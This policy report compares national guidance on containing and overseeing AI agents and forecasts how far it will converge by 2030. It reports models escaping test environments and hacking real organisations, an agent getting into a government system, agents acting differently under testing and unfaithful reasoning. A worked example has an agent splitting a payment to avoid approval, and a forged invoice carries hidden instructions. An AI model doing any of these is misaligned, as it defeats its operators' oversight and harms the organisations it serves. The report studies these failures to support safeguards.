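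Oppenheimer (2021), in *Developing Digital Capacity*, used policy documents from more than 100 states to compare the influence of outside experts who work directly with a government with that of its economic and security partners' policies. Experts made adoption more likely only for policies that technical agencies owned, while partners' policies did so only for those that security or economic bodies owned. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, wrote its strategy with direct help from the Organization of American States. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, also publishes a guide to writing such strategies. Most of the frameworks come from technical agencies, so these findings suggest that visiting experts and drafting groups, such as the European standards committees that Finnish officials joined, should matter more than alliances.

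Neither study measures whether the strategies have the same content. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) does this for 74 national AI strategies published from 2017 to 2025, recording which goals, approaches and principles each contained. Support for AI research appears in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, but human rights appear as a goal in only 23. Fewer than 30 emphasise legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin identified 95 strategies but left out those that were not public or not in English, so the full set may be more varied. They also recorded only whether a theme was present, so a country with one sentence on ethical AI counts the same as a country with a detailed plan to enforce it.

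## Where national guidance on AI agents agrees and differs

Singapore, the Five Eyes agencies and the US government agree on most of the precautions an organisation should take with an AI agent. They agree less on what those precautions involve in practice, and least on which jobs an agent should be given.

The newest of the three texts, the American *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies published it after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. The document calls agents "SI agents" because the US government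 now prefers the term "super intelligence", but it means the same kind of system.

The table compares six texts on ten items. "Specified" means the text gives at least one concrete measure or condition, "named" means it mentions the item only in general terms, and "absent" means it omits the item. "Named" is a cautious mark, so some texts may be more specific than it suggests. A dash means it is unclear how the text treats the item. The EU column covers the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, the Japanese column covers the AI Guidelines for Business, and the Korean column covers the AI Basic Act.

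| Item | Singapore | Five Eyes | US practices | EU | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an agent | Specified | Specified | Specified | Absent | Specified | Absent |
| Separate identity for each agent | Specified | Specified | – | Absent | – | Absent |
| Least privilege | Specified | Specified | Specified | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Limits on tasks | Specified | Named | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
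| Human approval | Specified | Specified | Named (for restarts) | Named | Named | Named |
| Logging | Specified | Specified | Named | Specified | Named | Named |
| Testing before use | Specified | Specified | Specified | Named | – | – |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Specified | Specified | Specified | Named | Named | – |
| Outside tools and suppliers | Specified | Specified | Named | Named | Named | – |
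| Who is answerable | Specified | Named | Named | Specified | Named | Named |

China is not included because its Implementation Opinions set goals for ministries rather than measures for the organisations that run agents. The Chinese agencies do define an agent, however.

### Shared topics, different requirements

IMDA gives concrete advice on all ten items and the Five Eyes agencies on eight. The EU and Korean laws do not define an agent or address separate identities or least privilege. Both laws focus on a system's purpose, such as recruitment or lending, whereas those three items concern how it is built and connected.

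The definitions overlap but differ in scope. IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative models and notes that others run on fixed rules or different neural networks. The American agencies write that agent systems typically combine at least one generative model with software that gives it tools, which leaves room for other kinds. Japan's definition covers any AI system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal. An older stock-control system that uses machine learning to order parts automatically could therefore count as an agent in Japan but fall outside the focus of Singapore's framework. Its status under the American practices would be unclear.

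Singapore and the Five Eyes agree most closely on agent identity. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity, linking it to a person, department or supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the same kind of identity and a central registry. They also tell organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent that isn't on it. The American list of technical controls doesn't include separate identities for agents, although the agencies mention credential management as groundwork.

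On other topics, the guidance often has the same purpose but recommends different measures. On least privilege, IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges. A company could follow either rule and break the other. On logging, IMDA wants organisations to prevent anyone from deleting the record of an agent's failures. The Five Eyes agencies would keep agents from writing to the logs and have a person review every request to delete them. Neither says how long to keep the logs. The EU sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, one of the few numbers in any of these texts.

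The texts also address different readers. IMDA writes for organisations that deploy agents, whereas the American agencies write mainly for those that train and test them, especially with unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). Their requirements therefore could not fully match even if the agencies agreed on everything.

No government appears to accept another's evidence about agents, including test reports, although Singapore has started to accredit testing firms and the American agencies recommend "independent, external auditors". Even within the United States, people disagree about whose reports should count. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies don't use established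 cybersecurity firms.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture wholesaler wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices in a shared mailbox, match each one to an order and pay it from the company's bank account.

In Singapore, the wholesaler would first consider whether the job suits an agent. The job scores badly on three of IMDA's risk factors, because financial transactions tolerate few errors, the agent reads emails from strangers, and payments are hard to reverse. If the wholesaler went ahead, it would tie the agent's identity to the finance department. A clerk with authority to spend $5,000 could not authorise the agent to spend more. The company would enforce this limit in the payment system instead of relying on the agent's instructions, test the whole process, and start with a small group of trained staff.

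The wholesaler could have a person approve every payment or only those above a set amount, since IMDA describes both arrangements.

One of IMDA's case studies describes much stricter limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference numbers and never sees salaries or bank details. This is the company's own account and gives no figures on errors, but the design shows how tightly an organisation can limit an agent while still letting it make payments.

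The Five Eyes agencies would probably have the wholesaler's agent match invoices to orders and leave a person to pay them, since bank details are sensitive and wrong payments are costly. They also suggest considering whether a simpler process would do, such as ordinary software that pays any invoice matching an order exactly. IMDA agrees that fixed workflows suit some tasks better. If the wholesaler later let agents make payments, the Five Eyes agencies would advise having one agent read invoices and another pay them, with fresh credentials for each payment and a person's approval for large ones.

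The American practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, so the wholesaler could use them. It would state the agent's task and limits in its instructions, let the agent connect only to the mailbox and the bank, through a monitored gateway, and build a way to cut it off quickly. It would also run drills and give suppliers a way to report problems.

The American definition of a control incident treats two similar losses differently. Suppose the agent may pay up to $5,000 without approval, and it splits a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000 to avoid waiting for a manager. This would probably count as a control incident, because nobody told the agent to do it and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The wholesaler should then preserve the evidence, stop the agent, check its safeguards before restarting it, and notify the affected supplier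 and the government. But if a forged invoice contains hidden instructions that redirect the $12,000 to a criminal, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause, because an attacker instructed it, so the wholesaler would handle the loss as an ordinary cyberattack.

Elsewhere the wholesaler would find less advice about paying:

- In the EU, paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of the wholesaler's duties would come from the GDPR, which applies if invoices contain personal data such as a sole trader's bank details. CIANum and CNIL's suggestions, such as a stop switch, would also suit a payment agent.
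- In Japan, the company that supplies the agent would restrict what it can do, and the wholesaler would check its payment history regularly.
- In South Korea, the Act would probably require little, because paying suppliers is unlikely to count as a high-impact use.
- In China, the binding rules offer less on payments than on data.

### Low-risk tasks or limited risks

The sharpest disagreement is over how to limit the use of agents. The Five Eyes agencies advise using them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", while IMDA advises limiting an agent until the remaining risk is tolerable. They differ partly on when to assess the risk. The Five Eyes limit seems to apply to the task before any safeguards, whereas IMDA bases the decision on the risk that remains after them.

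For example, suppose the wholesaler's account holds $400,000. An attacker who took control of an unrestricted agent could empty the account. Now suppose the bank will pay only approved suppliers, up to $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day. The most the wholesaler could lose in a day falls by a factor of 80, although the agent's task is the same. Under IMDA's method, the company could reasonably decide that this risk is tolerable. Under the Five Eyes advice the answer is unclear, because the agencies don't define "low-risk". The limits also don't make the suppliers' bank details less sensitive.

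This difference reflects a disagreement about how far an organisation can trust its safeguards. The Five Eyes agencies argue that methods for evaluating agents are so immature that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". They also warn that some agents behave differently during testing. If an organisation can't estimate how likely an agent is to fail, it makes sense to give the agent only jobs where failure does little harm. IMDA also accepts that testing can't anticipate everything, but concludes that organisations should put firm limits on agents, release them gradually and keep monitoring them.

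The summer's escapes support the cautious view, since even the companies that build the most advanced models failed to contain them. The American agencies now tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. But those incidents happened while companies were testing models, in some cases for their hacking ability. A limit that the wholesaler's bank enforces is also much harder to get around than one in software the agent can reach. IMDA's method is therefore most convincing when someone outside the organisation enforces the limits, while the Five Eyes rule is safer when the only safeguards are on the organisation's own systems.

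The two approaches overlap in practice. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend giving an agent more autonomy as evidence builds up, and classifying its actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which are all factors in IMDA's risk assessment. Some companies in IMDA's case studies also keep certain work off limits to agents. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy. It is building a system to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that system is in place.

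The guidance differs most in the default it sets for an organisation that doesn't do a careful assessment. A small firm with no security staff can follow the Five Eyes limit in an afternoon by keeping its agents away from money and personal data. IMDA's method takes expertise that the firm may not have, and applying it badly could give the firm a false sense of safety. A bank with a large security team loses more from a blanket limit, because it could run some riskier agents safely.

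### Copying, shared sources or the same problem

There is little evidence that these governments copied from one another. Singapore published its framework first, but the Five Eyes reading list includes no Singaporean document. The Five Eyes text also omits some of Singapore's more distinctive advice. When MDDI launched the framework, it highlighted automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The Five Eyes agencies recommend human approval at length but don't mention that reviewers may develop this bias. These omissions don't rule out influence, since officials may have read the framework and left that advice out.

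The evidence for shared sources is stronger. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies both list OWASP's 2026 top ten risks for agentic applications as further reading. Both also use the phrase "privilege compromise", which IMDA includes in a list of threats that refers readers to another OWASP document.

Older security controls are an even clearer source. The American agencies label many of their practices with codes from NIST's cybersecurity framework. Their practice on least privilege has the code PR.AA-05, which Italy also uses for managing access rights in its binding NIS2 measures. An Italian company on the NIS2 list may therefore already be legally required to do much of what the Americans recommend for agents, although Italy wrote its measure with people and ordinary software in mind.

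NIST's guide to handling security incidents, SP 800-61, is another common starting point. The American practices build on it. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, also refers to it in its text on AI incidents, but argues that such guides deal poorly with decisions nobody can observe and behaviour nobody can control. It adds criteria for whether an organisation can see what its AI system is doing and whether it can contain the system. The American agencies also add monitoring and containment measures for agents. The two governments could have made these additions separately, because anyone applying the older guide to an agent would notice the same gaps.

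The pattern of agreement also suggests that the governments drew on shared sources. Singapore, the Five Eyes and the United States agree most closely on least privilege, testing and monitoring, which security specialists recommended long before AI agents existed. They differ most on which tasks to give an agent, a question the older frameworks barely address. If one government had copied another's whole text, it would probably have copied the position on tasks too. But a government could also have copied only the uncontroversial parts and written its own rule on tasks, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

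Research by AI companies may be another source of agreement. IMDA warns that a model's account of its reasoning may not match what it did, and cites work by Anthropic. The Japanese ministries give a similar warning. Both could have drawn on the same research without reading each other's guidance, though there is no evidence that the Japanese ministries used Anthropic's work.

A shared problem best explains the recent advice on containing and shutting down agents. Australia, the UK and the United States all published such advice within three months of the OpenAI incident in July. They are close partners and may well have discussed the advice with each other, but each had an urgent reason to act whatever the others did.

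Guidance can also reach companies abroad without their own government adopting it. A week after the American practices came out, *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表 監視・緊急停止・証拠保全など10項目* (三村, 2026) explained them on a Japanese security site and picked out points for companies' incident response teams to check. If Japanese companies follow this advice, their practice could move closer to American guidance without any change to Japan's official guidance.

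## How far guidance on AI agents will converge by 2030

By the end of 2030, governments' guidance on AI agents will probably cover much the same topics, but a company that passes a test in one country will probably have to be tested again in most others. National cybersecurity frameworks followed the same pattern. But agents differ from what those frameworks cover, and a few companies could settle how agents work before governments agree on the details.

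The table gives forecasts for each level of convergence, and for one event that would bridge the biggest political divide. The probabilities are this report's own judgements, based partly on the earlier lags.

| Level | Event | Probability | Check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Official guidance on agents from Japan, South Korea and an EU body each covers at least eight of the ten items compared earlier | 80% | 31 December 2028 |
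| Topics | An international standard on the security of AI agents cites a government's text on AI | 85% | 31 December 2030 |
| Specific requirements | Binding rules in two or more countries name the same voluntary text on AI | 35% | 31 December 2030 |
| Acceptance of evidence | Two governments agree to recognise each other's tests or certificates for AI agents | 30% | 31 December 2030 |
| Across the political divide | All the Five Eyes countries and China sign one text with practical advice on AI agents | 7% | 31 December 2030 |

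Some of these events need a definition:

- In the first row, a general mention of an item is enough.
- The standard in the second row must come from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE or ETSI. A technical report doesn't count, but a citation in a standard's bibliography does.
- The binding rules in the third row must apply to agents, though they may cover other AI too. Purchasing rules count. The EU counts as one country, and so do the American states taken together. A standard that reproduces a government's text counts as that text.
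- The last row excludes technical standards and UN resolutions that countries adopt without a vote.

### What the earlier lags suggest

Japan's guidelines already mention eight of the ten items, so the first forecast depends on South Korea and the EU. Each probably has about a 90% chance of publishing something broad enough within two years, which gives 81% for both if the outcomes are independent. The French authorities have already asked the European Data Protection Board to write recommendations on agents.

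A standard is also likely to arrive by 2030. Britain's smart device code took 20 months to become a full European standard, and its AI code took just over ten. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), from the ITU's security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, lists 25 projects on agents, 17 of which the group started in June 2026. The group had approved none of them by the end of that month. One project, on the security of AI systems in general, had reached "determination", the stage at which the group considers a text ready for member states to decide on. The group's next full meeting is on 20–29 January 2027.

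Other standards bodies are slower. Most of the projects proposed to ISO in July 2026 are on a 36-month track (ISO, 2026). An ISO standard on agents that started in January 2027 would come out around January 2030 if it kept to schedule. IEEE, the engineering association, authorised its *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in September 2025 and is still working on it. That standard may not count, since its stated scope is a technical framework for commercial use.

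With so many projects under way, there is about a 95% chance that at least one body publishes a standard on agent security by the end of 2030. If one does, there is about a 90% chance that it cites a government's text on AI, because drafters usually list related documents and would find it hard to leave out NIST's. The chance of both is roughly 85%. If the standard had to cite a government's text specifically about agents, that chance would be nearer 65%. Either way, a citation would be weak evidence of influence.

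The lags for binding rules are much less encouraging. Italy made parts of the NIST framework binding 86 months after NIST published it, and Australia's device rules took effect 89 months after the British code. Two cases are very few, but if binding rules on AI agents took as long, they would arrive between March and June 2033, counting from Singapore's January 2026 framework. Counting from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, they would arrive between March and June 2030, just before the deadline.

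NIST's AI framework also has a head start, because Texas and Montana already refer to NIST's texts in their AI laws. Another country would have to do the same, which is far from certain, since the Law Library of Congress found no direct reference to NIST's cybersecurity framework in ten countries' laws nine years after it came out. ETSI's AI standard is the other main candidate. Together, the two justify an estimate of about 35% that two countries' laws will refer to the same AI text by 2030. For a text written specifically about agents, 15% seems more reasonable. Even if two countries do refer to the same text, they could still require different things, since each can add its own thresholds, as Italy did with NIST's outcomes.

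Mutual recognition may take longer for agents than it did for devices. Finland and Singapore agreed to recognise each other's device labels in 2021, 27 to 38 months after the British code. The same interval from Singapore's framework for agents would end between April 2028 and March 2029. But Finland and Singapore already had working labels and a common list of things to check, and neither exists for agents.

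The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, could fill part of this gap. About 30 countries, including all the Five Eyes but not China, accept one another's certificates within limits. In February 2026 ISO/IEC registered a project to add notes on AI to the standard and its evaluation method. If the project takes 36 months, it will finish in early 2029, and governments will have less than two years to test agents this way and agree to accept the results.

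Agents are also harder to certify than devices, because the supplier can replace an agent's underlying model and the user can connect it to new systems, such as a payment system, after it has been certified. A certificate for the old version would prove little about the new one. Governments will probably find it easier to recognise each other's tests of one narrow property, such as whether an agent can prove its identity. Singapore is the most likely partner in a first agreement on agents, because it has signed several for devices and has begun accrediting AI testing firms.

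### How far the comparison with cybersecurity holds

The best reason to rely on the older lags is that guidance on agents consists largely of older security advice. The American practices of October 2026 use the cybersecurity framework's codes. Governments may also extend an existing text to cover agents instead of writing a new one. At ETSI's security conference that month, a consultant's talk, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026), presented the European AI standard as a baseline for agents. If governments agree, the lag for agents should be counted from 2025 rather than from the release of a future text, which makes an early binding reference more likely.

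The comparison with cybersecurity frameworks is weaker on speed. NIST waited four years before it revised its first cybersecurity framework, whereas IMDA revised its framework for agents after four months. Suppliers may fix a flaw before anyone abroad has translated an agency's warning about it. For example, the ITU's security group is planning a report on the vulnerabilities of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IMDA also used as its main example. OpenClaw could change greatly, or lose most of its users, before the report comes out. NIST, NSA and CISA expect that "new technical solutions will continue to reshape the details of implementation" in their own field.

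Rapid change therefore helps guidance converge on the same topics, because general advice lasts, but makes it harder to converge on specific requirements, which go out of date, as parts of Australia's Essential Eight did.

Agencies now publish and revise guidance faster than they did in 2014, and ETSI has become faster too, but parliaments still need time to consult, draft and vote. The main exception is a serious incident, which can make a law urgent in a way that new technology alone doesn't. The Australian government accepted the recommendations of its review about four months after an OpenAI agent got into a government system.

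The other big difference is that a few companies supply the models behind most agents. When a government recommended a software inventory in 2014, each organisation had to make its own, but suppliers can build many of the controls for agents into the product. If the leading suppliers gave every agent its own identity and logged its actions by default, companies in Chile and Nigeria would have both controls whether or not their governments had published guidance. A study of government documents would miss this kind of convergence.

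Suppliers can also spread bad practice, as OpenClaw's permissive default settings show. Their influence would probably make practices converge in at least two separate groups, because many Chinese companies use Chinese agents that must already follow China's rules on content and data.

### Protocols as a rival to guidance

Technology companies also set shared rules by publishing protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different suppliers exchange tasks. Developers lose customers if their products don't support a popular protocol, which is a stronger incentive than most voluntary guidance offers.

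The American government has adopted this approach. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work, lists the initiative's three parts: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols; and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST wants these standards to spread the benefits of agents "across the world". According to AgentWiki, a weak source, the work includes making the MCP and Agent2Agent protocols work together.

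Protocols can settle some questions much more precisely than guidance can. For the furniture wholesaler whose agent pays invoices, a payment protocol could specify exactly how the agent proves which company it works for and how a bank reads a signed limit of $1,000 per payment. Every bank and supplier that used the protocol would handle the limit the same way. But the protocol couldn't settle whether $1,000 was too much, whether the wholesaler should let an agent make payments at all, or who should bear the loss if it paid a criminal. Governments disagree most about which tasks to give agents, and protocols will not help them much with that.

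International standards bodies know their standards for AI agents might come late. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security group, compares the work to developing the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, according to the ITU. The OSI model divides communication between computers into seven layers, and international bodies designed protocols to go with it. The US government required those protocols in its purchases from 1990. But a rival set, TCP/IP, which the government had helped fund, was already running on networks. TCP/IP became the basis of the internet, and the government dropped its requirement in 1995.

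Engineers still use the seven layers of the OSI model to describe networks that run on other protocols. International guidance on agents could similarly become a shared vocabulary for systems that run on protocols that others developed. That would count as convergence on topics and possibly in practice, but governments would have had little to do with the convergence in practice.

The ITU is trying to avoid this. Its security group asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet technical standards, to map its own work against the ITU's 25 projects and to cooperate on a common way of identifying agents and people. On 30 July 2026 the group also invited the ISO/IEC committees for security and AI to take part in its work on agents, according to the ITU. These invitations are a good sign for convergence, though many bodies are working on the same problem at once.

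### The political initiatives of late 2026

Four political developments could change the forecasts, but all of them concern the developers of the most advanced models more than the ordinary companies that use agents.

The Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, dates from 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Canadian government's list, as reported in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain why the Dutch list has three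 more countries.

The signatories promise to publish non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standardised format and create a shared public repository. This could help with mutual recognition, the hardest level of convergence, since governments can't accept each other's test results until they can compare them. Without this promise, the forecast for mutual recognition would be closer to 25% than 30%. The signatories also want to agree on how to classify incidents, which would let a government tell whether two countries' reports describe the same kind of failure.

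However, the declaration has no deadlines, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration weak. Among the Five Eyes countries, Canada and the UK signed, but the United States, Australia and New Zealand are on neither list. Singapore and China are also absent from both lists.

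The UK plans to go further during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

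This could matter more than the Paris Declaration because both the United States and China belong to the G20. The UK also has a good record of turning its codes into European standards, and it is offering other countries its institute's expertise, much as Belgium offered its partners a finished scheme. But a text that all G20 members can accept will probably be general. The fourth guardrail, for instance, is an aim that no tester could check.

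The UN is a slower route to convergence. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. It could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should use two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, to agree on common baselines and evaluation methods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

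Guterres made the first call at a summit in Barbados that also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, another initiative by a small state. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. These proposals don't specify how to secure an agent, but they could help more countries test agents themselves. Few governments can do that now, and those without testers have no evidence to exchange.

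US policy is the biggest obstacle to a common global text. In September 2026 President Donald Trump gathered leading technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Together with NIST's emphasis on industry-led standards, this suggests the US would accept shared technical standards much more readily than international oversight. A new administration could take a different view from January 2029, almost two years before the forecasts fall due.

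These politics explain the 7% chance that the Five Eyes and China will share a practical text. New Zealand was not among the first signatories of even the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a general statement of concern. It doesn't belong to the G20 either, so the Manchester Compact would count only if New Zealand joined separately. China and the United States also compete to sell AI, and security agencies rarely share advice with countries whose hackers worry them. A general declaration that people must keep control of AI is easier to agree on, and the chance that all six countries sign one by the end of 2030 is perhaps 25%.

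The ITU offers a quieter route to convergence, since all six countries belong to it. Its security group scheduled a working session in Chongqing for September 2026. If its members approve a standard on agents, Chinese and American companies could both follow it without their governments signing a joint text. It is doubtful, however, that American companies would pay attention to an ITU standard when NIST and their own suppliers offer others.

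### Three paths to 2030

#### A shared narrow core

The most likely outcome, at about 50%, is that most countries agree on a short list of precautions and differ on everything else. The list would probably include a separate identity for each agent, least privilege, logs and a way to stop the agent quickly. Countries would still differ on which tasks are safe to delegate and how much human approval to require. A company could build one agent for several markets, but it would need local settings and paperwork.

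The first signs could come early in 2027. The ITU's January meeting will show whether its members can approve even a general text on AI security. If Japan's next revision, expected in March, cites Singapore's framework or the Five Eyes guidance, advice on agents is starting to spread between countries. That spread also becomes more likely if Britain's NCSC publishes its promised formal guidance with agencies from outside the Five Eyes, as it did in 2023.

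#### Rival blocs

There is about a 20% chance that the main result is two or more groups of countries with incompatible requirements. The most likely split is between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, and it would probably begin with technology rather than guidance. If Chinese and American suppliers adopted different ways for an agent to prove its identity, a Malaysian exporter's purchasing agent might need a second system to deal with a Chinese factory's sales agent, and the Malaysian government would have to decide which system to recommend in its guidance.

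Early signs of a split would include a mandatory Chinese standard for agent identity that differs from the protocols American companies use, an American purchasing rule that excludes agents built on foreign models, and a breakdown in cooperation between the ITU and the IETF. A milder split could also occur within the West if the United States declined to use European standards, as one techUK member expected.

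The case against this path is that many security controls are the same everywhere. A Chinese bank has as much reason as an American one to stop an agent from deleting its own logs. Companies that sell in both markets would also push for compatible systems, as they did for earlier internet standards.

#### Law overtakes guidance

The remaining 30% is the probability that binding rules written for agents will become the main thing companies follow in most of the countries compared here. Serious incidents could bring this about quickly. The British government suspects that AI tools enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. It plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would cover attacks by agents as well as people, though it is not an AI law.

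The British government is in less of a hurry to regulate AI itself. It wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes a British rule on agents unlikely before the end of the G20 presidency. Australia and Singapore, which are reviewing their rules, could move first, as could the EU by explicitly adding agents to the AI Act.

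Voluntary guidance could survive in such a future by explaining the law, as CNIL's does, or governments could drop it, as Finland dropped its device label. Laws might not make countries' requirements more alike. The British bill would allow 24 hours to report a serious attack, while Italy's strictest rules allow one hour, so a company with systems in both countries would have to plan for the shorter deadline.
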